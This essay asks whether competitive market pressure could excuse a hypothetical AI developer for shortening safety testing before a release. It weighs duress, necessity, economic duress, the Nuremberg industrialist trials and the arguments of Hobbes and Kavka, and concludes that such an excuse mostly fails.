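English judges direct juries with the help of the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024). According to its summary, a defendant has the defence of duress by threats if:

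- they reasonably believed that someone had threatened death or serious injury to them, their immediate family or a person for whom they might reasonably feel responsible;
- they reasonably believed that the harm would follow at once or almost at once, and they had no reasonable way to escape it;
- the threat was a direct cause of the crime, though it need not have been the only one;
- a sober person of reasonable firmness, of the same age, sex and character, would have been driven to do the same;
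- they had not chosen to get involved in criminal activity where they knew, or should have known, that somebody might force them to commit a crime.

Once there is some evidence of duress, the prosecution has to disprove at least one of these points. That is often easier than it sounds. A threat of false imprisonment or of serious psychological injury is not enough. Jurors may not give the imaginary firm person the defendant's own timidity or emotional instability. And nobody can plead duress to murder or attempted murder, whatever the threat. (This last limit is controversial. Australia's Attorney-General's Department reports that the committee behind the country's model criminal code found no principled ground for it.)

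Duress also requires that the person making the threat demanded a crime. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018), describes a man whose loan shark threatened to hurt him and his girlfriend badly if he did not pay. He robbed several building societies to get the money. The Court of Appeal refused him the defence because the loan shark had never told him to commit a crime.

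Section 2.09 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for state legislatures, is broader. It covers anyone coerced by another person's use or threat of unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* gives the example of a chiropractor who said he had filed false medical claims for a gangster who would otherwise have killed him. Under the Code, the threatened force need not be deadly or imminent, but it must be force against a person. New York's duress statute keeps the firmness test but requires threatened force to be imminent.

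English courts also recognise duress of circumstances, where the danger comes from the situation rather than from someone's demand. In *R v Conway* the defendant drove recklessly because he feared for his life and his passenger's, and the Court of Appeal held that such a fear could excuse him. In *R v Martin* the court added that the defendant must have acted reasonably and proportionately to avoid death or serious injury. The danger must come from outside the defendant, so he cannot use his own impulses as a defence.

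Not every legal system recognises this second form, duress of circumstances. Australia's High Court confirmed in 2024 that it is not part of the country's common law, as the Judicial Commission of NSW notes. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code also requires a coercer, so someone who breaks the law to escape a fire or a flood has to rely on the Code's separate "choice of evils" defence. That defence is a justification, and it succeeds only if the harm avoided was greater than the harm done.

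### Market pressure and the elements

Nobody demanded anything of Pelham, so duress of circumstances fits its case better than duress by threats. The table uses the worse version of the facts, in which the missing weeks of testing would have covered attacks on hospital networks.

| What the law requires | Pelham's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of death or serious injury | It feared losing customers | Fails |
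| Reasonable belief in the danger | It had learned that the rival was about to release | Meets |
| Immediacy | The release was days away, but customers would leave over months | Meets in part |
| No reasonable escape | It had several ways to limit the loss | Mostly fails |
| A danger from outside | The rival chose its own date, but Pelham made its own promises about growth | Meets in part |
| The danger caused the wrong | The minutes of the meeting mention only customers | Meets |
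| A proportionate response | Patients bore a serious risk so that one company could keep its revenue | Fails |
| Reasonable firmness | This depends on how much loss a firm manager should accept | Open |
| No prior fault | This depends on what Pelham did before the test began | Open |

In court, the duress defense would fail at the top row. A moral critic might find that too strict, because the collapse of a business can do people great harm (threats to property and livelihood have their own case law), so the other rows are worth examining too.

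The immediacy of a threat matters mainly as evidence of whether the defendant could have escaped it. Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the leading English case, said that if the harm will not follow almost at once, there can be little doubt that the defendant could have gone to the police or avoided the crime in some other way. In *R v Batchelor* the defendant could have done so at any time over two and a half years, and the court did not let the jury consider the defence. Pelham had less time, but it could still have told customers when its model would arrive and why it was late, let a few of them try it under supervision, or asked its investors to wait five weeks.

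Pelham might answer that Batchelor could have called the police, while no authority would have made the rival finish its tests. The point has some merit, though it is a complaint about the market in general more than about this release. It is also not enough to excuse Pelham, because someone with no escape may still have to endure the threatened harm rather than commit the offence. The Attorney-General's Department draws this from the Australian rule that giving in must be a reasonable response.

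Many technology companies are in a position close to that of the debtor in the loan shark case. Pelham's investors may have demanded rapid growth and threatened to withdraw if they did not get it. Unless they also told Pelham to shorten its tests, doing so was Pelham's own idea, just as the robberies were the debtor's.

The legal test of firmness is based on a sober human being, so it suits Pelham's managers better than the company. Whether the managers pass depends on why the law excuses people under duress, and there are several theories about that.

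### An overborne will

One theory is that the threat takes over the person's will. Judges encourage it when they ask whether a defendant was "driven" or "impelled" to act. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) quotes Thomas Hobbes's version, in which a man who will die now if he obeys the law, and only later if he breaks it, will break it to gain time, so the threat of punishment cannot deter him. This argument does not help Pelham, because a company afraid of losing revenue can be deterred by a fine larger than the loss.

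The most careful judicial statement of the theory comes from the Supreme Court of Canada in *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), a case about a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska. The ship developed mechanical trouble in bad weather, headed for the Canadian coast and ran aground. The captain feared that it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. The smugglers were charged with importing the drug and pleaded necessity, since they had never meant to bring it to Canada.

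In *Perka v The Queen*, Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, treated necessity as an excuse. A summary of the case quotes his view that it is unjust to punish someone who had no other viable or reasonable choice. The act must have been "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts". Dickson called this moral involuntariness, as distinct from physical involuntariness. A lost climber who breaks into a mountain cabin to avoid freezing to death controls his movements and knows what he is doing, but he has no real choice. Dickson did not mean to approve of such acts: "Praise is indeed not bestowed, but pardon is". A jury had acquitted the smugglers, but the court upheld an order for a new trial and held that the trial judge should have dealt with whether they had a reasonable legal alternative.

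The Supreme Court of Canada later gave moral involuntariness constitutional protection. In *R. v. Ruzic (M.)*, it struck down statutory rules requiring that the threat be immediate and the threatener present, because these rules allowed courts to convict people whose actions were morally involuntary.

"Involuntary" is the wrong word for what coerced people do. The Hawaii State Legislature concedes in its *Commentary on §702-231*, which accompanies a duress statute similar to the Model Penal Code's, that their conduct results from a conscious decision. Berger argues in *Emotions and the Veil of Voluntarism* that the language of involuntariness hides a moral judgment about who is blameworthy, and that courts should make this judgment openly. The firmness test supports him. If people were excused because their will was overborne, a timid defendant would have a better defence than a brave one,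 but English juries have to ignore timidity.

Even a generous version of the theory does not cover Pelham. Pelham's managers weighed one launch date against another. Wanting to keep customers may be a normal instinct in business, but they still had a reasonable choice, unlike the climber, whom the cold left with none.

### Fair opportunity and fair expectations

The philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin argue that duress excuses because of the person's situation rather than the state of her will. On their view, people are responsible for what they do if they can recognise the reasons for and against it, can act on those reasons, and have a fair opportunity to use both abilities. Insanity damages those abilities, whereas duress leaves them intact but takes away the fair opportunity to use them.

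Pelham's managers plainly had the abilities. They also had the opportunity in an ordinary sense, since they could have continued testing on Monday morning. But opportunities can be more or less "fair". An opportunity to do right is fairer when it would lead to a bad quarter than when it would lead to bankruptcy, so a developer close to collapse could claim that its opportunity was only partly fair. However, Brink describes duress as a case in which another person wrongfully interferes with our opportunities. A rival that releases an undertested model may wrong the public, but it does not obviously wrong Pelham by competing with it. To claim duress, Pelham would have to drop the requirement of a wrongdoer, as English courts did when they accepted duress of circumstances.

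John Gardner thought that justification requires the agent to have acted for the justifying reason, but that a person is excused if she lived up to what we were entitled to expect of her. If she showed as much courage as a decent person in her position should have, we have no complaint about her character, even though she did the wrong thing.

The defence depends on what "expect" means. The Hawaii commentary bases it on the idea that the law should not condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. If "expect" means "predict", that idea would excuse any developer in an industry where most companies cut their tests when a rival moves. The commentary to the *Model Penal Code* offers a better formula, that it would be hypocritical to hold people to a standard that judges could not affirm they themselves "should and could comply with". Because this formula includes "should", common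 behaviour alone does not set the standard.

Gardner also thought that what we may expect of people depends on their roles. We expect a firefighter to face more danger than a passer-by, and she can't excuse running away by saying that a passer-by would have done the same. A company that trains some of the world's most capable models, and publishes a policy for doing so safely, has taken on a role of this kind. We may expect its managers to withstand more commercial pressure than the owner of a shoe shop, because much more depends on whether they do.

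### The view that duress is a justification

Peter Westen and James Mangiafico take the minority view that duress is a justification, so a coerced person who did all that we could expect of her did nothing wrong. Agule, in *Distinctive Duress*, holds that duress works as an ordinary justification in some cases and an ordinary excuse in others. One of his examples is a father who speeds to get his injured child to hospital, and many people would say that the father was right to do so. Berger, in *A Choice Among Values*, argues against *Perka* that necessity is a justification as well.

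Justice Bertha Wilson raised a related worry in a separate opinion in *Perka*. She thought courts should assess everyone as equals, whatever pressures acted on their wills. If the law excuses one person because she was frightened, the person she injured may reasonably ask why someone else's fear should matter so much.

English law is hard to reconcile with the view that duress is a justification. Someone who helps a coerced person commit a crime is guilty of it, even if the coerced person has a complete defence. That makes sense if the crime was wrong and only the coerced person has an excuse, but it would be strange if the crime was the right thing to do. The firmness test also supports treating duress as an excuse, because being firm is different from judging correctly. A witness may hold out against threats for as long as anyone could ask and still do wrong when she finally lies. American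 lawyers still disagree about the question, as the titles of Huigens's *Duress Is Not a Justification* (2004) and Bergelson's *Duress is no excuse* (2018) show.

If a developer compares its position to duress but insists that its safety standard has not changed, it is committed to the majority view that duress excuses a wrong act without justifying it, so it has to admit that it did wrong.

Of the theories that treat duress as an excuse, fair opportunity comes closest to covering market pressure. It doesn't require panic, and if we drop the requirement that a wrongdoer make the threat, it doesn't require a threat of violence either. It also allows a partial excuse where a court would excuse fully or not at all. At most, this would mitigate Pelham's blame. But the theory might also count against Pelham. If the test is whether someone had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, there is no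 reason to look only at the week of the release, and Pelham may have had better opportunities a year earlier.

### Prior fault and entry into the race

Aytach Hasan worked as a driver and minder for Claire Taeger, who ran an escort agency. Her boyfriend, Frank Sullivan, had a reputation as a violent drug dealer. Hasan said Sullivan had talked to him about three murders Sullivan had recently committed. In January 2000, Hasan said, Sullivan and another man ambushed him outside his home and ordered him to steal the contents of a client's safe, or he and his family would come to harm. Hasan broke into the client's house with a knife but could not open the safe.

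In the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), Lord Bingham quotes the four questions the trial judge gave the jury. The last was whether Hasan had voluntarily put himself in a position in which he knew he was likely to face threats. The jury convicted him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, partly because the judge had not asked whether Hasan foresaw pressure to commit this type of crime, but the House of Lords restored it. According to a student summary, *R v Hasan*, Lord Bingham reasoned that anyone who "becomes or remains" associated with criminals loses the defence of duress if he knows or ought to know that they may compel him to do things, even if he does not foresee what they will make him do.

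An article in Family Law criticises the rule, arguing that the other judges should have taken up Baroness Hale's concern for frightened women whom violent men coerce into crime. A woman in that position may have had very little say in whom she lived with. American rules are somewhat gentler. Under the Model Penal Code, which Hawaii's duress statute follows on this point, defendants lose the defence if they recklessly put themselves where duress was probable. If they were only careless about the risk, they lose it only when carelessness is enough for the offence.

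Founding a frontier developer resembles Hasan's conduct in that a founder who expects a race also expects pressure to cut corners, and goes ahead anyway. Some developers certainly foresaw this pressure. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, had a footnote meant to prevent a race to the bottom. The English rule would deny the excuse to a founder who honestly failed to foresee the pressure but should have, while the American rule might still allow it. The word "remains" is relevant to a company that joined the field before anyone was racing, because it has since had several years to notice the race.

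The rule in *Hasan* does not apply unchanged to AI companies, because starting one is legal and joining a gang of violent criminals is not. Lord Bingham defended the rule as a way to discourage people from associating with known criminals, and nobody has a similar reason to discourage all AI research.

*Perka* suggests a principle that carries over better. The Crown argued that the smugglers could not plead necessity because they were engaged in crime. The court disagreed because their venture, though disreputable, had not made a shipwreck likely. But Dickson doubted that a situation was an emergency if a reasonable observer would clearly have foreseen it. On this principle, the legality of the earlier choice matters less than whether it made the later pressure predictable, so even a respectable company can fail the test.

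Investors can also help to create the pressure, by backing a developer on terms that only a very fast release schedule could satisfy. They can hardly cite that pressure later to defend the company. An investor who foresaw the same race but funded the developer on terms that protect its testing time has helped to reduce that pressure.

A founder may reply that she entered the race to make it safer, because careless companies were going to build these models anyway and it was better to have a careful one among them. Anthropic's present policy gives a similar reason for staying in, which is that the least careful developers would set the pace if responsible ones fell behind. This reply is serious because it denies that entering was a fault. The fairest comparison may be with someone who joins a gang to talk its younger members out of violence. He foresees the danger as clearly as Hasan should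 have, but most of us would judge him less harshly if the gang's leader later forced him into a burglary.

The reply is hard to reconcile with a plea of pressure, though. On this story, Pelham existed to keep its safeguards when others did not, which meant withstanding commercial pressure. A lifeguard who took the job because the other lifeguards were careless can't use choppy water as an excuse, though she might have one in a storm far worse than anyone could have predicted. Likewise, a developer might have some excuse if the pressure turned out to be of a wholly different order from what it foresaw, but one rival releasing a comparable model a few weeks early falls far short of that.

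Good intentions at the start also create a duty to prepare. If the founder expected a race and meant to behave well in it, we would expect her to have cash reserves for a delay, investors who had agreed to one, and a rule that let the safety team hold up a launch. If she made these preparations and the pressure overwhelmed them anyway, her account of why she entered is believable and her prior fault is small. If she didn't, we have less reason to believe her, and Pelham could have avoided being put in that position without giving up much.

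The decision to found a company is usually too remote to carry much of the blame for one shortened test. Later and more specific choices are better evidence of fault. Suppose that in January Pelham's managers promised a large customer that they would deliver the model by the end of June, knowing that it would not be ready for testing until the start of that month. That left too little time for an eight-week test. The rival's news in the third week may have determined the exact day the test ended, but the managers' promise had already made it nearly certain that the test would end early.

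## Economic loss as a defence in law

Pelham's plea of duress failed at the first requirement because its managers feared for the company's revenue, not for anyone's life. Many other defendants have argued in court that they harmed someone to avoid losing their money, job or business. English and American criminal courts have almost always rejected this defence. A German court once accepted it from a coachman, and some of Germany's biggest industrialists made a similar argument at Nuremberg.

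### Why English and American courts refuse

Alexander M'Growther, a tenant of the Duke of Perth, joined the Jacobite rebellion of 1745. At his trial for treason, witnesses said that the duke had threatened to burn the houses and drive off the cattle of any tenant who would not follow him. The judges held that fear for houses and goods did not excuse joining a rebellion, even though M'Growther probably owned little else. The only excuse they recognised was force against the person and a present fear of death. The jury convicted M'Growther.

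English courts still exclude economic threats from duress. In *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), a man who had smuggled cocaine said that criminals had threatened to kill him and to reveal his homosexuality, and that he was heavily in debt to his bank. The Court of Appeal held that he could plead duress if the death threats were one of several reasons he acted. Without those threats, the debt could not have supported the plea.

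The Model Penal Code's "choice of evils" defence, unlike its duress defence, can cover threats to property, so in principle someone can justify damaging a cheap fence to save a valuable barn. But American courts have been unwilling to accept a defendant's own poverty as a defence. In *State v. Moe* (1933), unemployed people in Washington State asked the Red Cross for more flour and took groceries from a shop when they did not get it. The state's Supreme Court refused them a necessity defence, reasoning that it would let individuals take the law into their own hands.

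The law has good reasons to be strict about this defence. Most people who steal or cut corners on safety are short of money or afraid of becoming so, and an excuse that covered them all would leave little of the law on theft or safety. Lost money is also easier to replace than a lost life, and where insurance, unemployment pay and bankruptcy courts exist, it is fair to expect people to bear the loss first and seek help afterwards. Finally, an economic threat is hard to distinguish from a temptation. A company that forecast 40% growth and now expects 10% can describe the difference as a loss, although it is still growing.

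The rule is cruder than the reasons for it because it depends on the kind of loss threatened, regardless of size. A threat to break M'Growther's leg would therefore have helped him more than a threat to leave his family without food or shelter for the winter. A court may need a rule that juries can apply, but someone who only wants to know how much to blame a person can consider how bad the loss would have been.

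### The coachman and his horse

German lawyers know the case as *Leinenfänger*, the word for a horse that traps the reins under its tail. A cab owner told one of his coachmen to drive such a horse, although both men knew about its habit. The coachman feared he would lose his job if he refused. In 1896 the horse caught the rein, the coachman lost control while trying to free the rein, and the cab hit a blacksmith and broke his leg.

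Prosecutors charged the coachman with negligently causing bodily injury. The trial court acquitted him, and in March 1897 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the acquittal. It accepted that he had known an accident was possible, but held that fault also depended on whether he had a duty to disobey his employer and lose his position rather than expose other people to this danger. The trial court had found that nobody could expect that of him. Germany did not introduce unemployment insurance until 1927, so a coachman who lost his job might soon have been without food.

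The case helped to found the doctrine of *Unzumutbarkeit*, the idea that the law may not demand more of a person than can reasonably be expected. Reinhard Frank, a criminal lawyer, gave the doctrine a theoretical basis in 1907 by comparing two men who embezzle money. One is a well-paid cashier with no family and expensive hobbies. The other is a postman on a modest wage with a sick wife and many small children. Both act knowingly and intentionally, yet most of us would blame the postman less. Frank concluded that culpability depends on the circumstances in which someone chooses as well as on what he knows and intends.

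Another German lawyer, Berthold Freudenthal, argued in 1922 for a general excuse on this basis, but in 1932 the Reichsgericht held that people who commit intentional crimes can rely only on the excuses in the statute book. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses someone who breaks the law to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty. It does not mention jobs or property, so for intentional crimes German law is close to English law. The coachman's excuse survives mainly in cases of negligence.

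That is still useful to a developer. If any criminal case supports Pelham's managers, this one does, because like the coachman, they took a risk they knew about but did not intend to hurt anyone.

Pelham, however, is in the position of the cab owner, who chose the horse, could have replaced it, and kept the fares. The Reichsgericht excused a coachman who would have lost his livelihood by refusing. It did not suggest that the owner could have defended himself by saying that other cab firms used bad horses too. An engineer who shortened a test on her manager's orders has a better claim to the coachman's excuse than the company does.

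On Frank's reading, the coachman had an excuse but not a justification, so the horse still should not have been on the street and somebody had to remove it.

### Industrialists at Nuremberg

After the Second World War, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried the leaders of three companies that had used forced labour: Friedrich Flick's coal and steel group, the arms manufacturer Krupp and the chemicals company I.G. Farben. Their crimes were far worse than ending a safety test early, but the judgments are relevant because the defendants said that pressure had left them no choice. The judges had to decide how far the defendants had acted out of fear rather than for business reasons.

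*The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law* (Heller, 2011) explains why defendants liked to plead necessity, a term the tribunals used interchangeably with duress. The statute that governed the trials allowed superior orders only as mitigation, but all the tribunals agreed that someone with a valid plea of necessity should go free. The defendant had to have acted in response to a "serious evil". The tribunals never defined that phrase, but Heller concludes that the evil had to involve the possibility of physical violence.

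Flick and his five co-defendants had the most success. The state set their production quotas and allocated the forced workers, and the tribunal accepted that the state's secret police would have punished obstruction immediately and savagely. In December 1947 the tribunal acquitted four of the six on the forced-labour charge.

The tribunal convicted Flick and a colleague, Bernhard Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger quota of freight cars for one of the group's factories and had helped to obtain a large number of Russian prisoners of war to build them. *The Krupp Trial* (1948), the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report on the later case, quotes the tribunal's explanation that the plant's managers had started this themselves, to keep the factory "as near capacity production as possible". Because Flick and Weiss had acted from a commercial motive and not out of fear,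 the tribunal denied them the defence it allowed their colleagues.

Alfried Krupp and eleven officials of his firm made the same plea. They said that Albert Speer's ministry had fixed their quotas, that only prisoners and forced workers were available in sufficient numbers, and that they would have suffered dire consequences if they had refused. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Opinion and Judgment of Military Tribunal III* (1948) convicted eleven of the twelve on this charge and acquitted one for lack of evidence.

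The Krupp judges used a test that was in one way more lenient than the English one. They asked what danger each defendant honestly believed he was in, without comparing him to a hypothetical person of reasonable firmness. But they also required that the threat made him do something he would not otherwise have done. If he already wanted what the regime wanted, no threat had overpowered his will. They found that the firm had an "ardent desire" to employ forced labour.

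The tribunal then compared the harms under a rule that required an evil "both serious and irreparable" and a response in proportion to it. According to *The Krupp Trial*, the tribunal thought the worst likely result of disobedience was that Krupp would have lost his plant and the other defendants their posts. The prosecution had alleged that the firm used more than 55,000 foreign workers, 18,000 prisoners of war and 5,000 concentration-camp inmates over about five years.

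The defendants also claimed to have feared something worse than losing a plant. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal observed that even in a concentration camp, they would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed every day to starvation and air raids. It also noted a contradiction in their defence. They said they had obeyed because they were terrified of the Gestapo, but claimed to have defied it when they wanted credit for helping their workers. For example, the firm's managers claimed to have fully backed a company doctor who did not want to carry out a Gestapo order about pregnant workers.

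Two men in the trial record had lost or given up their positions. A document that the defence itself produced showed that the army had dismissed a General Thoenissen for refusing to deport French workers. One of the defendants, Ewald Loeser, had resigned from Krupp during the war over a policy disagreement, and by 1944 he was the German government's trustee for the Dutch electronics company Philips. Neither case proves what would have happened to Alfried Krupp if he had refused, but both make the loss of his post look like a realistic estimate of the consequences.

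Loeser's sentence divided the court. The presiding judge, Hu Anderson, believed that Loeser had worked with the underground against Hitler and had narrowly escaped execution after the plot of July 1944. Anderson wanted to acquit him but thought that a judge had no discretion over guilt, so he agreed to the conviction and argued that the time Loeser had already served was punishment enough. The majority gave Loeser seven years. Anderson's proposal is a clear example of mitigation. He based it on what Loeser had done against the regime and did not mention what Loeser stood to lose.

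Krupp was sentenced to twelve years in prison and forfeited all his property. In 1951 the American High Commissioner for Germany released him and returned his property as an act of clemency, which did not make the plea of necessity any more valid.

The Nuernberg Military Tribunal in the I.G. Farben case, which had delivered its verdicts the day before the Krupp judgment, held that a government order excuses a defendant only if it deprives him of a "moral choice". He loses the plea if he was responsible for the order, went further than it required or acted on his own initiative. The judges drew partly on a French tribunal's conviction of the steelmaker Hermann Roechling, who had urged the authorities to conscript about 200,000 young Belgians and to obtain Russian boys of about 16 for the iron industry. The French tribunal acquitted two of his colleagues because there was no evidence that they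 had taken any initiative.

On this basis the American judges convicted five Farben men over forced labour, most of them for helping to build a factory at Auschwitz with prisoners from the camp. Most of the other directors were not convicted on the charge. Judge Paul Hebert, a member of the same Nuernberg Military Tribunal, thought this far too lenient. He believed that under the governing statute, government compulsion could only reduce the punishment, and that the company had cooperated willingly in any case.

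None of the three tribunals accepted fear of commercial loss as an excuse. The Flick managers whose defence succeeded had pleaded fear of a police state. The Krupp judges gave some weight to the loss of a plant, since they compared it with the harm to the workers. Their reasoning might therefore excuse a company that did something much less serious to avoid ruin, but not if it would have done the same thing without that threat.

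### Economic duress in contract law

Judges take economic threats more seriously when one party to a contract has used them against the other. Under the doctrine of economic duress, a party can undo an agreement if the other side obtained it by illegitimate economic pressure. English courts developed the doctrine from the 1970s. The party that wants to escape the contract has to show that:

1. the other side made an illegitimate threat or applied illegitimate pressure;
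2. the pressure caused it to agree;
3. it had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

*Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989) illustrates the steps. Kafco, a small importer of basketware, had won an order from Woolworths and hired Atlas to deliver the goods at a fixed price per carton. Atlas had overestimated how many cartons would fit in a load, and it refused to carry any more unless Kafco agreed to a minimum charge for each trailer. Kafco signed because of this threat to break the contract, and it could not find another carrier in time to keep the order it depended on. The court refused to make Kafco pay the extra charge.

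Pressure is harder to call illegitimate when the threat is to do something legal. The UK Supreme Court considered this in *Times Travel v Pakistan International Airlines* (2021). Times Travel was a small family travel agency in Birmingham that earned almost all its income from selling the airline's tickets, and no other airline then flew direct between Britain and Pakistan. Many agents believed that the airline owed them commission. In 2012 the airline gave lawful notice to end their contracts and cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60. It offered a new contract on condition that the agency gave up its claims for past commission. Times Travel signed, and later asked the courts to undo the agreement.

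It won at trial but lost in the Court of Appeal, and all five Supreme Court judges ruled against it. They accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but only rarely. Lord Hodge, writing for the majority, found two kinds of case in the earlier decisions. In one, somebody uses what they know about a crime to extract a payment or a promise from the offender or the offender's family. In the other, somebody facing a legal claim uses reprehensible means to put the claimant in a weak position, then makes the claimant drop the claim. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), for instance, a failed company's former chairman used forgery and false evidence to obstruct its liquidators until they settled with him.

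Pakistan International Airlines had driven a very hard bargain, but it had done nothing of that sort. It also genuinely believed it did not owe the commission. Lord Burrows would have made this belief central. On his approach, pressure of this kind is illegitimate if the stronger party deliberately made the other more vulnerable and then demanded a waiver in bad faith, without believing it had a defence to the claim. Neither approach lets a company escape a contract merely because it was desperate and the other side was a monopolist.

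### Why the doctrine does not help a developer

Economic duress would not give a developer a defence against people harmed by its weaker safety. Judges accept that fear of losing a business can leave someone without a real choice, but the doctrine gives the pressured party a remedy against whoever applied the pressure. Kafco therefore did not have to pay what Atlas demanded. If Kafco had responded to the pressure by using unsafe drivers who injured a cyclist, its dispute with Atlas would have been no defence to the cyclist's claim.

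An English court took this view of a far worse threat in *Gilbert v Stone* (1647). Twelve armed men had threatened to kill the defendant unless he entered the plaintiff's house and took his horse. The court still held him liable for the trespass, because the plaintiff could not get compensation from the men who made the threat and would otherwise have had none. Hospital patients harmed by a flaw in Pelham's model are no more likely to get compensation from Pelham's rival.

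Pelham's rival also demanded nothing. The customer to whom Pelham had promised the model by the end of June did make a demand, but a customer who threatens to buy elsewhere if delivery is late is threatening only to do what customers are free to do. If this customer had used illegitimate pressure and Pelham could undo the contract, Pelham could have dropped the June deadline and finished its tests. A successful claim of economic duress would therefore weaken its excuse for the early release.

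Courts hardly ever treat competition as illegitimate pressure, even when it is ruthless. In *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow* (1892), a group of shipowners cut freight rates and gave rebates to loyal merchants to drive a rival out of the China tea trade. The House of Lords held that the rival had no claim because the group had used no unlawful means. Legislators have since banned some tactics of this kind, such as selling below cost to protect a monopoly, and sabotage and bribery were never fair competition. But releasing a comparable product first is a very ordinary way to compete.

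The rival's light testing might change that if it broke the law. German law, for example, lets a company sue a competitor for breaking a rule that regulates conduct on the market in the interest of consumers or other participants, and courts have applied this to product-safety rules. Pelham would then have a real grievance and could ask a court to stop the rival's sales, which would protect the public as well as Pelham. Releasing its own undertested model would add a second danger.

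### What separated the pleas that worked

| Who pleaded pressure | What they stood to lose | Who bore the harm | Did they welcome what they had to do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M'Growther | House and cattle | The Crown and the rebels' opponents | No, by his own account | Convicted |
| The coachman | His job | A passer-by, who broke his leg | No | Acquitted |
| Four Flick managers | Their liberty or their lives | Forced workers | No, the tribunal found | Acquitted on this charge |
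| Flick and Weiss | The same, they said | Forced workers | Yes, they sought more work and more prisoners | Convicted |
| Krupp and ten officials | A plant or a post, the tribunal thought | Forced workers | Yes | Convicted |
| Kafco | An order it depended on | Kafco itself | No | Did not have to pay |

Only Kafco escaped a bad bargain because of a purely commercial loss, and only in its case did the harm fall on no one else. When the harm fell on a stranger, the defendant had to face a much more serious loss, such as his freedom or the wages he lived on. M'Growther faced a loss that serious and his defence still failed, which is hard to reconcile with the coachman's acquittal. Part of the explanation is that M'Growther intended to join the rebels, whereas the coachman hoped to avoid an accident.

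Pelham exposed patients to serious danger because it feared losing some of its revenue. A developer with ten employees and a month's cash would have a stronger case, much closer to the coachman's, if it skipped a check on a flaw that could at worst garble a few invoices.

Most of the Nuremberg cases depended on whether pressure had compelled the defendants to act or only given them a pretext. This question is easier to overlook because a company may do exactly the same thing in either case. Pelham's earlier messages could show which it was. If its managers had defended the eight-week test against every complaint until the rival's news arrived, the news probably made them shorten it. If they had been asking the safety team since spring to settle for three weeks, they used the news that same Friday as an opportunity to make a cut they already wanted.

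## Market insecurity as an excuse without a threat

Pelham could at least point to its rival's launch date, but most competitive pressure is not tied to a specific event. A developer whose rivals have announced nothing still knows that one of them could take its customers within months, and it plans accordingly. Duress is a poor model for this situation. Silver and Garofalo point out that people who plead duress are reacting to an immediate set of circumstances, whereas a company in a competitive market is always insecure. They look for a better model in Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a government.

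### Hobbes on rules that others may break

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining forces with others in the same danger. So nobody is safe in the state of nature. A state of nature requires only a known readiness to attack, not actual fighting, and it can exist between some people and not others. In a civil war, for example, the two sides are in a state of nature towards each other, but soldiers on the same side are not.

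Hobbes thought that moral rules, which he called laws of nature, still partly bind people in this condition. They always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so a person must sincerely want them to be followed and must follow them whenever that is safe. But they do not always bind in action (*in foro externo*), because someone who keeps them where nobody else does makes himself "prey to others". On Silver and Garofalo's reading, he may break them only to protect a vital interest, meaning one so basic that a moral duty to sacrifice it would be unreasonable. Vital interests include survival and whatever else makes a life worth living, but not getting ahead of other people.

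An agreement can bind people even when they feel insecure. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break any agreement when doing so benefits him. Hobbes concedes that mutual promises are void while each side has cause to fear that the other will not perform. But once the other side has performed, or some power can make it perform, breaking your promise is against reason, because you cannot count on allies who know you would cheat them. If two developers promise each other eight weeks of testing and one has finished, the other cannot use insecurity as an excuse for stopping after three.

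Hobbes is much stricter about people who live under a government. In the chapter *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations*, he accepts fear as a defence only if it is fear of bodily harm and the person can see no other escape. He also excuses a starving man who steals food that he cannot get for money or charity. Killing someone because he will probably try to kill you later is a crime if you had time to ask the authorities for protection. If the government collapses, people may protect themselves as best they can, except for those who helped to bring it down. By the same reasoning, a developer that lobbied against a testing law has a weak claim to the excuse that no law restrained its rivals.

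Companies today live under governments, so anyone who applies Hobbes's excuse to them has to show that the state leaves them unprotected in some way that matters.

### Kavka's defensive violations

Kavka's *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* (1983) applies Hobbes to business. It treats much of morality as a system of mutual restraint that benefits everyone so long as most people comply. Kavka argues that it is wrong to break a rule to gain an advantage over people who keep it (an offensive violation), but often permissible to break it to avoid a disadvantage against people who already do (a defensive violation).

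In one of Kavka's examples, two distrustful rivals are stuck in a lift, each pointing a gun at the other. Pointing a loaded gun at someone is normally wrong, but neither man can safely lower his first. Another example comes from an American steel executive's description of the Italian corporate tax system. Companies understated their profits by 30 to 70 per cent, and officials treated the declared figure as an opening bid. When the manager of one American bank's subsidiary reported its real profits, the bank paid more than its fair share. Kavka admires the manager's honesty but denies that morality required it.

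He puts four restrictions on defensive violations:

1. No authority effectively punishes people who break the rule. A law that nobody enforces does not count.
2. The company is vulnerable enough for its rivals' violations to threaten it. A dominant or widely diversified firm is not.
3. The vital interests of its owners or employees depend on its survival and profitability. Kavka thinks a company has no significant right to survive for its own sake.
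4. What the violator stands to lose outweighs both the harm to innocent people and the unfairness to competitors who still keep the rule.

Hobbes gave the first two, and Kavka thinks he overlooked the fourth. The fourth matters most for AI safety. In the lift, each gun endangers only the other gunman. If the lift were full of children, it would be doubtful whether either man could keep pointing his gun, however reasonable his fear of the other.

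The unfairness to honest competitors is easier to miss. A company that starts paying bribes because some of its rivals do will also take business from rivals that refuse. It free-rides on their restraint and may push them into bribery too. Kavka counts the danger that compliance will break down in this way as part of the harm, and he gives business leaders and trend-setters a special responsibility to keep the rules because others copy them. Frontier developers are in this group, since other companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks.

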